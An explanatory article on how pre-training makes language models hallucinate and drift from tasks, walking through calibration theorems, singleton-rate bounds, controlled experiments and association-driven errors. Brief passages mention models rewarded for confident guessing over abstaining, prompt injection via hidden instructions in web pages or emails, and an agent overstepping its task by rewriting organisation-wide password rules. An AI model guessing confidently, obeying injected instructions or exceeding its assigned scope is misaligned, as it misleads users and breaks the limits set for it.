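# How pre-trained biases in language models cause hallucination and task drift, and how they are measured

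## Pre-training, hallucination and task drift: what the terms mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In the first stage of building a model, called pre-training, developers train it to predict text from a very large collection of books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

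Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with apparent confidence, which researchers call hallucination. They also sometimes carry out a different task from the one in the prompt, which is called task drift. Both failures can come from a pre-trained bias, a strong and systematic tendency, learned in pre-training, to favour some outputs over others. This tendency can persist even when the facts or instructions in the prompt call for a different output. "Bias" here has its statistical meaning, not the sense of prejudice against a social group.

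### Tokens and the training objective

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which may reach a model as the four tokens D/EEP/SEE/K. The model doesn't receive the letters inside "EEP" as separate units, which is one reason models can miscount letters.

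Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \hat{p}(x_1)\cdot\hat{p}(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdot\hat{p}(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens and the bar means "given". Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions, so that the training text receives as high a probability as possible. Statisticians call this maximum-likelihood estimation. In practice developers minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

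$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

where $p$ is the distribution that the training text comes from and $\hat{p}$ is the model's approximation of it. If the model gave a probability of 0.5 to the token that actually came next, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the model gave it 0.01, the token adds 4.6.

The formula has no term for truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same work for general readers, points out that the training text carries no true/false labels, only examples of fluent language. Suppose a corpus gives the date of a battle in a hundred sentences, seventy with the same wrong date and thirty with the right one. The loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong date a probability of 70%. A model that put all its probability on the right date would be more truthful,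 but its loss on the seventy sentences with the wrong date would be infinite.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that the pre-training objective creates pressure towards error even when the training text contains no errors, if that text is finite and some of its facts follow no pattern. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn, unlike spelling, which recurs in regular ways.

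The pre-training objective also has no term for following instructions. A model that has only been pre-trained treats an instruction as the opening of a document and continues it with the kind of text that tends to follow such openings. Carrying out the instruction is only one possible continuation. An exam paper in the corpus, for example, may follow one question with five more instead of an answer.

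Next-token prediction teaches a model something about the world. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that a model needs long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and the rules of chess to continue a chess game. Likely text is also true text in a very wide range of cases, which is why next-token prediction works at all. Hallucination and task drift occur in the cases where the two differ.

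### Base models and assistants

A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained. It can serve as a crude assistant if the prompt is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, optionally after some sample conversations. The model then predicts the assistant's next reply. The prompt makes helpful replies the most probable continuation without changing the model's parameters.

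Post-training changes the model's parameters. Developers give the model many dialogues and adjust it so that accurate, helpful replies become more probable and inaccurate or harmful ones less so. They do this partly by fine-tuning on example replies and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and is adjusted according to the score each one receives. Marks and colleagues argue that the resulting model still predicts text, but now predicts what one particular character, "the Assistant", would write. They are unsure how complete that account is.

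Post-training starts from the pre-trained parameters, so tendencies from pre-training can survive it. Post-training can also add new tendencies. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, attributes sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, to post-training. The chatbots that most people use have been through both stages, so a test on such a chatbot measures the combined effects of both.

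### Prior, log-odds and calibration

A model's prior is what its training makes it likely to write, before the particular prompt has any effect. Suppose a model gives "jelly" a probability of 0.90 as the next word after "peanut butter and", and "honey" 0.10, if we ignore all other words. These probabilities are its prior for this phrase. Now a user pastes in a recipe for a peanut butter and honey sandwich and asks for a shopping list. The right word is "honey", and whether the model writes it depends on how far the recipe shifts the probabilities.

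Log-odds are a convenient scale for this because evidence adds to or subtracts from them under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. They are the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, here $\ln(0.90/0.10) = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in favour of "jelly". Zero would mean that the model favours neither word, and a negative value would mean that it favours "honey". If the recipe supports "honey" over "jelly" by a factor of five, it subtracts $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$, which leaves about 0.6, or a 64% chance of the wrong word. A factor of fifty lowers the log-odds to about −1.7 and the chance of "jelly" to 15%. The sum is an idealisation, because a neural network may not combine its training with its prompt this way. But it gives "the prior outweighs the prompt" a definite meaning, which is that the log-odds still favour "jelly" after the prompt's evidence is subtracted. Whether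 that happens depends on the strength of the evidence as well as the prior.

A prior of this kind helps a model predict text, but it may also influence tasks where it shouldn't. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* starts from the training objective and predicts that the probability of a piece of text will affect a model's performance even in tasks such as reversing a list, where the correct answer doesn't depend on probability.

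Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that is 80% confident on a set of images and should be correct on 80% of them. The answer to an open question can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so one has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings before comparing them with the facts. Nakkiran and colleagues call agreement at that level semantic calibration.

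They also explain why pre-training should favour calibration. If a model is 70% confident on a group of two-answer questions but gets only 60% of them right, lowering its confidence to 60% cuts the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pre-training is designed to reduce loss, so it should make such an easy correction.

Calibration is a much weaker property than accuracy. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 365 possible birthdays for a stranger is about as well calibrated as possible, but any date it prints is almost certainly wrong. The reader sees only that date, not the probabilities that would show how uncertain the model was.

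### Hallucination against the world and against a source

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Plausibility matters because gibberish doesn't mislead anyone. Falsehood is harder to define, because an output can be false relative to two different things.

A model hallucinates against the world if, for example, it tells a user that a small town's public library opened in 1924 when it opened in 1931. It hallucinates against a supplied source if a user asks for a summary of a lease with rent due on the ninth of the month and the summary says rent is due on the first. Anyone with the lease can catch the lease error, but catching the library error takes outside evidence.

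The two standards can conflict. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a hypothetical prompt which states that Google was founded in 2001. If the model answers 1998, its answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the prompt.

Published work uses these terms inconsistently. An older pair, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, comes from text-generation tasks with a source document. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is a fabrication that nobody can verify. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, keeps both words but defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. Other researchers distinguish factuality (correctness about the world) from faithfulness (consistency with the input). The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025)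 counts violations of the user's instructions as failures of faithfulness, so by its definition some task drift is a form of hallucination.

The definition in *HalluLens* is useful for studying pre-training because it separates a model that departs from what it learned from one that accurately repeats a falsehood in its corpus. But applying it requires knowing what was in the corpus. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that, for several widely used sets of trivia questions, nobody has generally established that the pre-training data contain all the answers. The simpler distinction between errors about the world and departures from the source can be applied without access to the corpus.

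### Task drift

A user asks a model to translate the sentence "What is the capital of Peru?" into French, and the model replies "Lima". The model has answered the question instead of translating it. The reply is not a hallucination in the sense of contradicting facts about the world, because it is true. A prior learned in pre-training would explain the reply well, since questions in ordinary text are very often followed by their answers, but the example alone cannot prove that explanation.

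Drift can also be gradual. For example, a user asks at the start for replies of under fifty words. The first few comply, but by the twelfth the replies run to two hundred. *Drift No More?* (2025) studies this kind of drift, in which a model slowly stops following its original constraints as later turns pull it away from them.

The term began in security research with a narrower meaning. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), which looked for signs of attack in a model's internal activations, used "task drift" to mean departing from the user's instruction because of instructions hidden in outside data, such as a web page or an email. Following a hidden instruction counts as drift even if the instruction is harmless, because the model should have treated the text only as data. The translation example involves no attacker or outside document, so it would fall outside this definition.

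Later writers have used the term more loosely. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes task drift as the deviation of an agent (a model that acts through software tools) from its assigned objective, and classes it with other unauthorised changes of objective. In one example, a support agent assigned to find out why one user cannot log in starts to rewrite the password rules for the whole organisation. The paper distinguishes such cases from a single bad step within the right task, as when an agent ordering groceries on a budget adds an expensive blender.

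That boundary is also useful for ordinary prompts. The faulty lease summary was a hallucination rather than drift because it was still a summary of the lease. Some errors could be called either, as when a model ignores the lease in the prompt and summarizes a typical lease instead.

### Why a wrong answer does not reveal its cause

The wrong date for the library, 1924, could have come about in several ways, and the output would look identical in each.

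The model may lack the fact, perhaps because no document in its training text gave the opening date, or because one did but training left no usable trace of it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty shelf.

Their lost key is a fact that the model has stored but does not produce. In their example, a model can answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which famous band first played there. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context resembling the original text, and as known only if the model can answer all of several rephrased and reversed questions about it. In both cases the model must be right in more than half of its gradable attempts. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, make a similar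 distinction and explain that the two cases need different remedies. A model without the fact should consult an outside source or decline to answer, while a model that has it may only need a different prompt or an intervention in its internal computation.

The model may instead have misread the task. Perhaps 1924 is the year the town approved the money for the library, and the model correctly answered a related question.

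Training may also have rewarded guessing. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point with a random date, but earns nothing for "I don't know". Over many such questions, a model that guesses can expect to outscore one that abstains. If developers tune or select models by such scores, a model may answer "1924" even when it assigns nearly equal probability to many years.

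Other causes, according to Kalai and colleagues, include falsehoods copied from the training text, prompts unlike anything in that text, and problems that no computer could solve in reasonable time. The causes can also combine. The model may have no record of the library's opening, and a reward for guessing may explain why it gave a date anyway. The prior would then explain why it gave 1924, a believable year for a small-town library, rather than 1624.

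Even a well-documented bias in a language model may not come from pre-training. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces systematic biases in models' reasoning to three origins. Pre-training text contains the errors of the people who wrote it. In most current models, the architecture lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, which can make the order of information matter more than it should. Post-training on human ratings can then amplify the raters' leanings. A consistent bias in a finished chatbot could therefore come from any of the three, and stronger evidence that it came from pre-training requires a comparison with the base model or some knowledge of the training text.

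## Why models guess facts that were rare in training

A model trained only on true sentences would still get some birthdays wrong, and a simple count of the training text gives a rough estimate of how many. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their setting did not include prompts or abstention (replies such as "I don't know"). In April 2026, they and two co-authors published a more general version in *Nature* that allows both.

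In the newer argument, Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model that rarely produces falsehoods can be used to sort true statements from false ones. So if nothing in the training text helps to sort true statements of some kind from false ones, a calibrated model will produce falsehoods of that kind.

### The "is it valid?" problem

Take one person, a retired plumber called Ada Finch, and the 365 sentences that could state her birthday (ignoring 29 February). These sentences form the set of plausible texts, $\mathcal{X}$. It splits into the valid texts $\mathcal{V}$, here a single sentence, and the errors $\mathcal{E}$, here the other 364. The training text follows a distribution $p$ and contains no errors, so $p(\mathcal{E}) = 0$. The model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is the probability that a text it generates is an error:

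$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$$

In what Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, a test-taker must label each text "valid" or "error". A coin toss decides where each text comes from. On heads, the text is drawn from $p$ and is always valid. On tails, it is one of the errors, each equally likely to be picked.

A language model can take the test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. One labels an item "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. A model that generated nothing but errors, with no preference among them, would give each exactly this probability. The share of items that receive the wrong label is the misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Theorem 1 of the *Nature* paper links it to the error rate:

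$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many more errors than valid texts. The last term measures miscalibration. If $T$ is the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold, then $\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$. For example, if the model generates texts from $T$ 40% of the time but they make up only 30% of the training distribution, $\delta$ is 0.1.

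The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. One kind is labeling an error as valid. Each error mislabeled this way appears in the test with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as often. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to the model's rate of generating errors as to its rate of sorting mistakes.

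The opposite mistake is to label a valid text as an error. Let $B$ be all the texts at or below the threshold. Valid texts from $B$ come up in the test with probability $p(B)/2$, and doubling that gives $p(B)$. The model's own probability for $B$ is within $\delta$ of $p(B)$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of it is on valid texts, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest, at least $p(B) - \delta - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, is on errors. Adding the bounds for the two kinds of mistake gives the theorem.

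### Why pre-training makes δ small

The theorem holds for any model whatever, but it only forces errors when $\delta$ is small. Pre-training should make it small for the same reason that it favours calibration in general, as Kalai and colleagues show with a short calculation. Suppose someone multiplies the model's probability for every text in $T$ by a factor $s$ and rescales so that all the probabilities still sum to one. The slope of the cross-entropy loss at $s = 1$ is then

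$$\left.\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(T) - p(T)$$

and the size of this slope is $\delta$. If it isn't zero, a slight change in $s$ would lower the loss, and a model flexible enough to make that change should end up with a small $\delta$.

This is a weak kind of calibration, because it compares totals at only one threshold.

### One birthday, four models

Suppose a model's training data is sampled from text that always gives the right date when it mentions Ada Finch's birthday, but the sample never mentions her birthday. The table compares four things the model might do.

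| Model's behaviour | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 1/2 | 0 | 363/364 (99.725%) | 364/365 (99.726%) |
| Always gives the right date, by luck | 0 | 0 | below zero | 0 |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 1/2 + 1/728 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 1/2 | 1 | below zero | 0 |

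In the top row, each date has probability 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date gets the label "error". This label is correct for all the tails items and wrong for all the heads items, so the misclassification rate is one half. No text passes the threshold, so $T$ is empty and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, almost exactly the true error rate.

The two models at the bottom are badly calibrated, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for either. One is always wrong and the other never is (its reply counts as a valid text, so $|\mathcal{V}|$ is 2). Giving up calibration makes it possible to avoid errors, but doesn't by itself make a model more truthful.

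A model that always abstains gives the sentence with the correct date a probability of zero, so its loss on that sentence is infinite. Spreading probability evenly over the 365 dates gives a loss of $\ln 365$, or about 5.9, the lowest that can be guaranteed without knowing the date. The training objective therefore favours the guessing model in the top row over the one that always abstains, even though the guessing model almost always prints a wrong date.

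### Estimating what the training text left out

A model can memorise the birthdays that appear in its training text, but across many people it can do no better than chance on the others. The training data hold no information about an absent birthday, so the proof of the general result can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Whatever labels the model's probabilities imply for the 365 dates, they will be wrong half the time on average. The proof doubles this labelling error to bound the model's error rate, which is therefore at least roughly the probability that a question concerns a fact missing from the training text.

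Statisticians call that probability the missing mass. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it from the training text alone, by counting the items that appear exactly once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 birthday records, and 2,000 of them are the only record of a particular person's birthday. If we remove one record at random, there is a 20% chance that the birthday in it appears nowhere in the other 9,999. The removed record is like the next one we might have collected, so about 20% of new records should contain birthdays that the corpus lacks.

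A fact that appears exactly once is a singleton, or in some papers a "monofact". Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, as the number of singletons divided by $N$, the number of training examples. They ignore examples in which the answer is an abstention when they count singletons. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

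Here $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a prompt, such as a question about one person's birthday. If that number differs between prompts, $m$ is the smallest. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The 20% is a rounded figure for very large corpora. With 364 possible wrong dates and a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 7.7% for a million training examples, 18.0% for a hundred million and 19.3% for ten billion.

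This result holds even for a model that gets every singleton right. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen, including those it saw once, and guesses evenly on the rest. All of its errors concern facts it never saw, and the singletons only indicate how many of those there are. Its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so the lower bound is nearly the best possible.

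Real models have limited memory and may also fail on facts that appeared once or a few times in training. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat this as a storage problem and compare a model to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items belong to a set and saves space by sometimes accepting an item that doesn't. They prove that when memory is limited and true statements are rare among plausible ones, the most efficient strategy gives high confidence to some false statements instead of abstaining or forgetting, even with perfect data and optimal training. The singleton rate may therefore understate a real network's errors on patternless facts.

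A larger corpus does not necessarily have a smaller share of facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which can leave a fact with only one appearance. Much of what people write down, such as the minutes of a town meeting, interests no one else and so appears in only one place.

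### Why spelling and capital cities escape

Pre-trained models rarely misspell words. Because spelling is regular, a model can learn to tell valid spellings from invalid ones, so its misclassification rate is low, and so is the minimum error rate implied by Theorem 1. Models can avoid arithmetic errors for the same reason. Kalai and Vempala call facts like 572 < 120,523 systematic, because a learner can work them out from rules without having seen them. Birthdays are arbitrary facts, which a learner can only get from its training data.

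Capital cities are arbitrary too, since no rule predicts that Australia's capital is Canberra. But the training text names each capital many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero and the bound does not limit how accurate a model can be about them.

A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Books and articles are listed in library catalogues, reference lists and their authors' web pages, so few of them should appear only once in the training text. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the way the network stores titles causes these errors, since a plain database built from the same text would be more reliable.

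Some models are also a poor fit for their task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence with "He", it can use only the words "out of", so it can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it was trained on. A model that used more of the preceding words would do better.

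The statistical argument also doesn't explain hallucinations that are unsupported by a source the model was given. A model summarising a lease has the lease in its input, and Kalai and Vempala note that a system that can check its output against the source can filter out the mistakes.

### Experiments with controlled facts

Nobody outside the large developers can count the singletons in a commercial model's training text, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built their own training sets and controlled how often each fact appeared. They tested the 2023 theorem, which has the same form as the newer one. According to the theorem, the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration and two terms that are negligible for large data sets.

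Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records with six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A bigram model can hallucinate by joining the first half of one true record to the second half of another. Miao and Kearns repeated records according to a Pareto distribution, in which a few records are very common and most are rare, and varied the singleton rate by changing the distribution's shape. They trained each model on 10,000 records and then used it to generate another 10,000.

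As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem predicts this direction. The slope is only half of what a perfectly calibrated model would show, but the models also became less calibrated as singletons increased, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns didn't check the inequality strictly. They found that the exact coefficients varied widely between models and data sets, and used the theorem as a guide to which quantities matter.

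They then held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some training records twice. Each model learned from 5,000 records, and in some cases repeating 312 of them (about 6%) halved the hallucination rate. The effect disappeared when they repeated every record, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In the second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned pre-trained neural networks on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, subject, job title and employer. They used two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, all small by current standards. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again went with less hallucination, and also with faster learning.

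Repeating examples had mixed results:

- In the smallest T5 model, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%.
- When they repeated the examples at the start instead, the T5 models ended up hallucinating as much as before.
- In the GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, while late repetition increased it.
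- Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models.

The gain for GPT-2 was much smaller than the headline 40%, and the GPT-2 results matter more for today's chatbots because most of them share its basic design.

It is also unclear how useful the gain is. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting a model write biographies without a prompt. A model that has seen some biographies ten times as often will tend to write those, and they are true. In a separate test, the T5 model completed sentences about particular people. Its accuracy stayed at about the same level as before the repetition, whereas without repetition it kept slowly improving. So the model made fewer false statements partly by keeping to what it had learned well, which wouldn't help a user who asks about somebody else. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may become predisposed to mention the repeated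 facts. They suspect that repeating the singletons, instead of a random sample, would work better, but did not test this.

These experiments support the link between rare facts and hallucination in a setting where researchers could change one factor at a time. They are weaker evidence about pre-training, because the neural networks learned the biographies in fine-tuning, from short texts that followed a few templates.

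### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem predicts errors even when the training text contains none. Real corpora contain falsehoods, which a model can copy, and Kalai and colleagues expect those to add to the errors that the theorem predicts. The result would also apply to a model that produced whole documents at once instead of one word at a time. Any distribution over documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions, so the pressure to make errors comes from matching the distribution of the text.

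The theorem still applies when "I don't know" is added to the training text to discourage guessing. A calibrated model learns to give that answer as often as it appears in the text. That frequency depends on what the writers didn't know, which may have little to do with gaps in the model's knowledge.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive, because the theorem treats each answer as random and unrelated to every other answer. Real facts are rarely like this. A person's name gives some clue to the decade and country of their birth, and someone who eats the same lunch every day is predictable after a week. Kalai and Vempala allow for limited patterns like these, but their guarantee becomes too weak to be useful when many people are predictable. The theorem is therefore most convincing for details such as exact dates, and much less convincing for questions like "What was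 this surgeon's first degree?", where an informed guess is often right.

The theorem also assumes that users' questions cover the same facts, in the same proportions, as the training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails. Error rates could also be lower, because if most users ask about famous people, whose birthdays appear many times in the training text, a model will make fewer mistakes than its singleton rate suggests.

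The result assumes that the model is calibrated, which limits it to base models. In OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the property in their theorem, but the change is in the direction they would expect from training that reduces hallucination. For a finished chatbot, $\delta$ may be large, in which case the singleton rate sets no minimum for its errors.

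Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination in the setting of the 2023 theorem. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, almost all of this probability falls on false statements. For example, if there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, then with 95% confidence at least 98% of it falls on false statements. A model that spreads the probability widely puts most of it on false statements because they are so numerous, and a model that concentrates it on one statement almost certainly picks a false one.

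In that setting, only a model that never goes beyond its training data can be sure to avoid hallucination. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. A model that adds two numbers it has never seen together also goes beyond its training data, but it can be right every time. Das and Srivastava also relaxed their assumptions in an experiment with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The innovation rate, or how often a model went beyond its training data, closely tracked the hallucination rate. However, the judges only decided whether each text could pass as a review, which measures coherence more than truth.

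### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some papers, such as *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), conclude that no language model can avoid hallucinating. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable, using the theory of computation. Some problems, such as determining whether a given piece of computer code will ever stop running, are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case correctly. However capable a model becomes, it will fail on infinitely many cases of such a problem. The paper also argues that a model of finite size must make errors on information that it can't compress.

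Both arguments apply to a model that must always give a definite answer. A model that may abstain can reply "undetermined" when it can't work out whether the code stops, and "I don't know" when it hasn't stored a fact. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions stored in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

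The theorem applies only to base models that predict well enough to be calibrated, and only to facts that they couldn't have learned or inferred. As the researchers acknowledge, a base model could avoid errors by reciting documents from an error-free corpus or by always abstaining. Either model would be very bad at predicting new text, which is what pre-training is for.

Hallucination is inevitable in a trivial sense, because most language models give every possible string at least a tiny probability and so will eventually produce a falsehood. Kalai and Vempala set this aside because a model that produced one falsehood in a billion replies would cause no trouble. Only the rate matters, and they state that their lower bound for calibrated models doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

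*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can avoid all hallucination by abstaining on every input, but it would then be useless. It is harder to find how large a class of questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. The database with a calculator can answer only a tiny class. A chatbot that answers a much larger one has to detect when it lacks a fact, and its developers have to train it to say so. However, most of the tests they use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

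## How frequent associations displace facts the model knows

A model may complete the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The singleton rate can't explain this mistake, because the training text gives Obama's birthplace, Honolulu, many times. But the text also mentions Obama and Chicago together very often. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such an association can produce a false answer as easily as a true one.

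Many of current models' errors seem to involve facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had encoded most of the facts in their test but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, and 11–12% when they reasoned in writing first. These recall failures, or "lost keys", made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that a model gave with near certainty, and checked where the right answer ranked among the possible next tokens. For well-known facts, the right answer was in the top five about half the time. For obscure facts, its median rank was between 16 and 42, and more than a third of the right answers were outside the top hundred. This suggests that another answer has often pushed a well-known fact down a few places, while the model may hardly have learned the obscure ones. A high rank doesn't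 prove that the model learned the fact, though, since a plausible guess can also be in the top five.

### Errors that use the same route as correct answers

When a model correctly recalls a fact about a person, its early layers build up information about that person. Its middle layers pass this information to the end of the prompt through attention, the mechanism that lets one position in a text draw on earlier ones, and its upper layers then extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the words that named the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as an "associated" hallucination if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, and as "unassociated" if it didn't, such as a random city given for someone absent from the model's training data.

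LLaMA-3-8B completed 8,787 of 12,293 sentences incorrectly, and 1,406 of those errors (16%) were classed as associated. The threshold for that label was the average for correct answers, which is strict because many correct answers must fall below it.

The errors were sorted by blocking attention, so that test can't also show that associated errors resemble correct recall. Cheang and colleagues tested the resemblance by corrupting the model's internal representations of the subject and of the last token. Both changes disrupted associated errors about as much as correct answers, and had less effect on unassociated errors. They also tried to train models to decline to answer only when they would be wrong. The trained models declined in 82% of the unassociated cases but only 33% of the associated ones.

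Associated errors were more common for popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. They made up 1% of all responses about the least popular group and 14% about the most popular, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. The model was therefore wrong much less often about the most popular group, but roughly 29% of its errors there came from association, compared with 1% for the least popular group.

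### Adding up the associations in a prompt

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) explains which words in a prompt produce such errors. In its example, the open model Olmo-7B has to name a successful singer who was born in New York and whose first name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits the description, but the model may write "Elton John", who doesn't. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. Elton John wrote songs for that film, and the association raises the likelihood of his name even though the sentence is negative.

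The account is about subsequences, which are words taken from a text in their original order, with gaps allowed. "Lion … King … El" is a subsequence of the prompt above. The association between an input subsequence $\tilde{s}$ and an output subsequence $\tilde{o}$ is

$$\Psi(\tilde{o},\tilde{s}) = \log\frac{P(\tilde{o}\text{ in output}\mid\tilde{s}\text{ in input})}{P(\tilde{o}\text{ in output})}$$

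Suppose "Elton John" appears in 2% of all outputs, but in 10% of outputs when the prompt contains "Lion King". The association is then $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. An association of zero would mean that "Elton John" is equally likely to appear whether or not the prompt contains "Lion King".

If the subsequences in a prompt $s'$ are independent of one another, their associations simply add up:

$$\log P(\tilde{o}\text{ in output}\mid s') = \log P(\tilde{o}\text{ in output}) + \sum_{\tilde{s}\text{ in }s'}\Psi(\tilde{o},\tilde{s})$$

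Like the log-odds for "jelly" and "honey", this is a sum, with one term for each subsequence. If two answers are equally common overall, the one with the larger total of associations is more likely. If "born in New York" makes "Elvis Crespo" only twice as likely ($\ln 2 \approx 0.7$), "Lion King" outweighs it. The independence assumption is unrealistic because words in a sentence depend on one another. Sun and colleagues offer this part as intuition rather than a rigorous proof.

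Some researchers distinguish two kinds of error. If the strongest association for the wrong answer is much stronger than the strongest one for the right answer, the model is confidently wrong. If the two are about equal, and especially if both are near zero, the model picks between the answers by chance. Errors about facts that appeared only once in training are mostly of the second kind.

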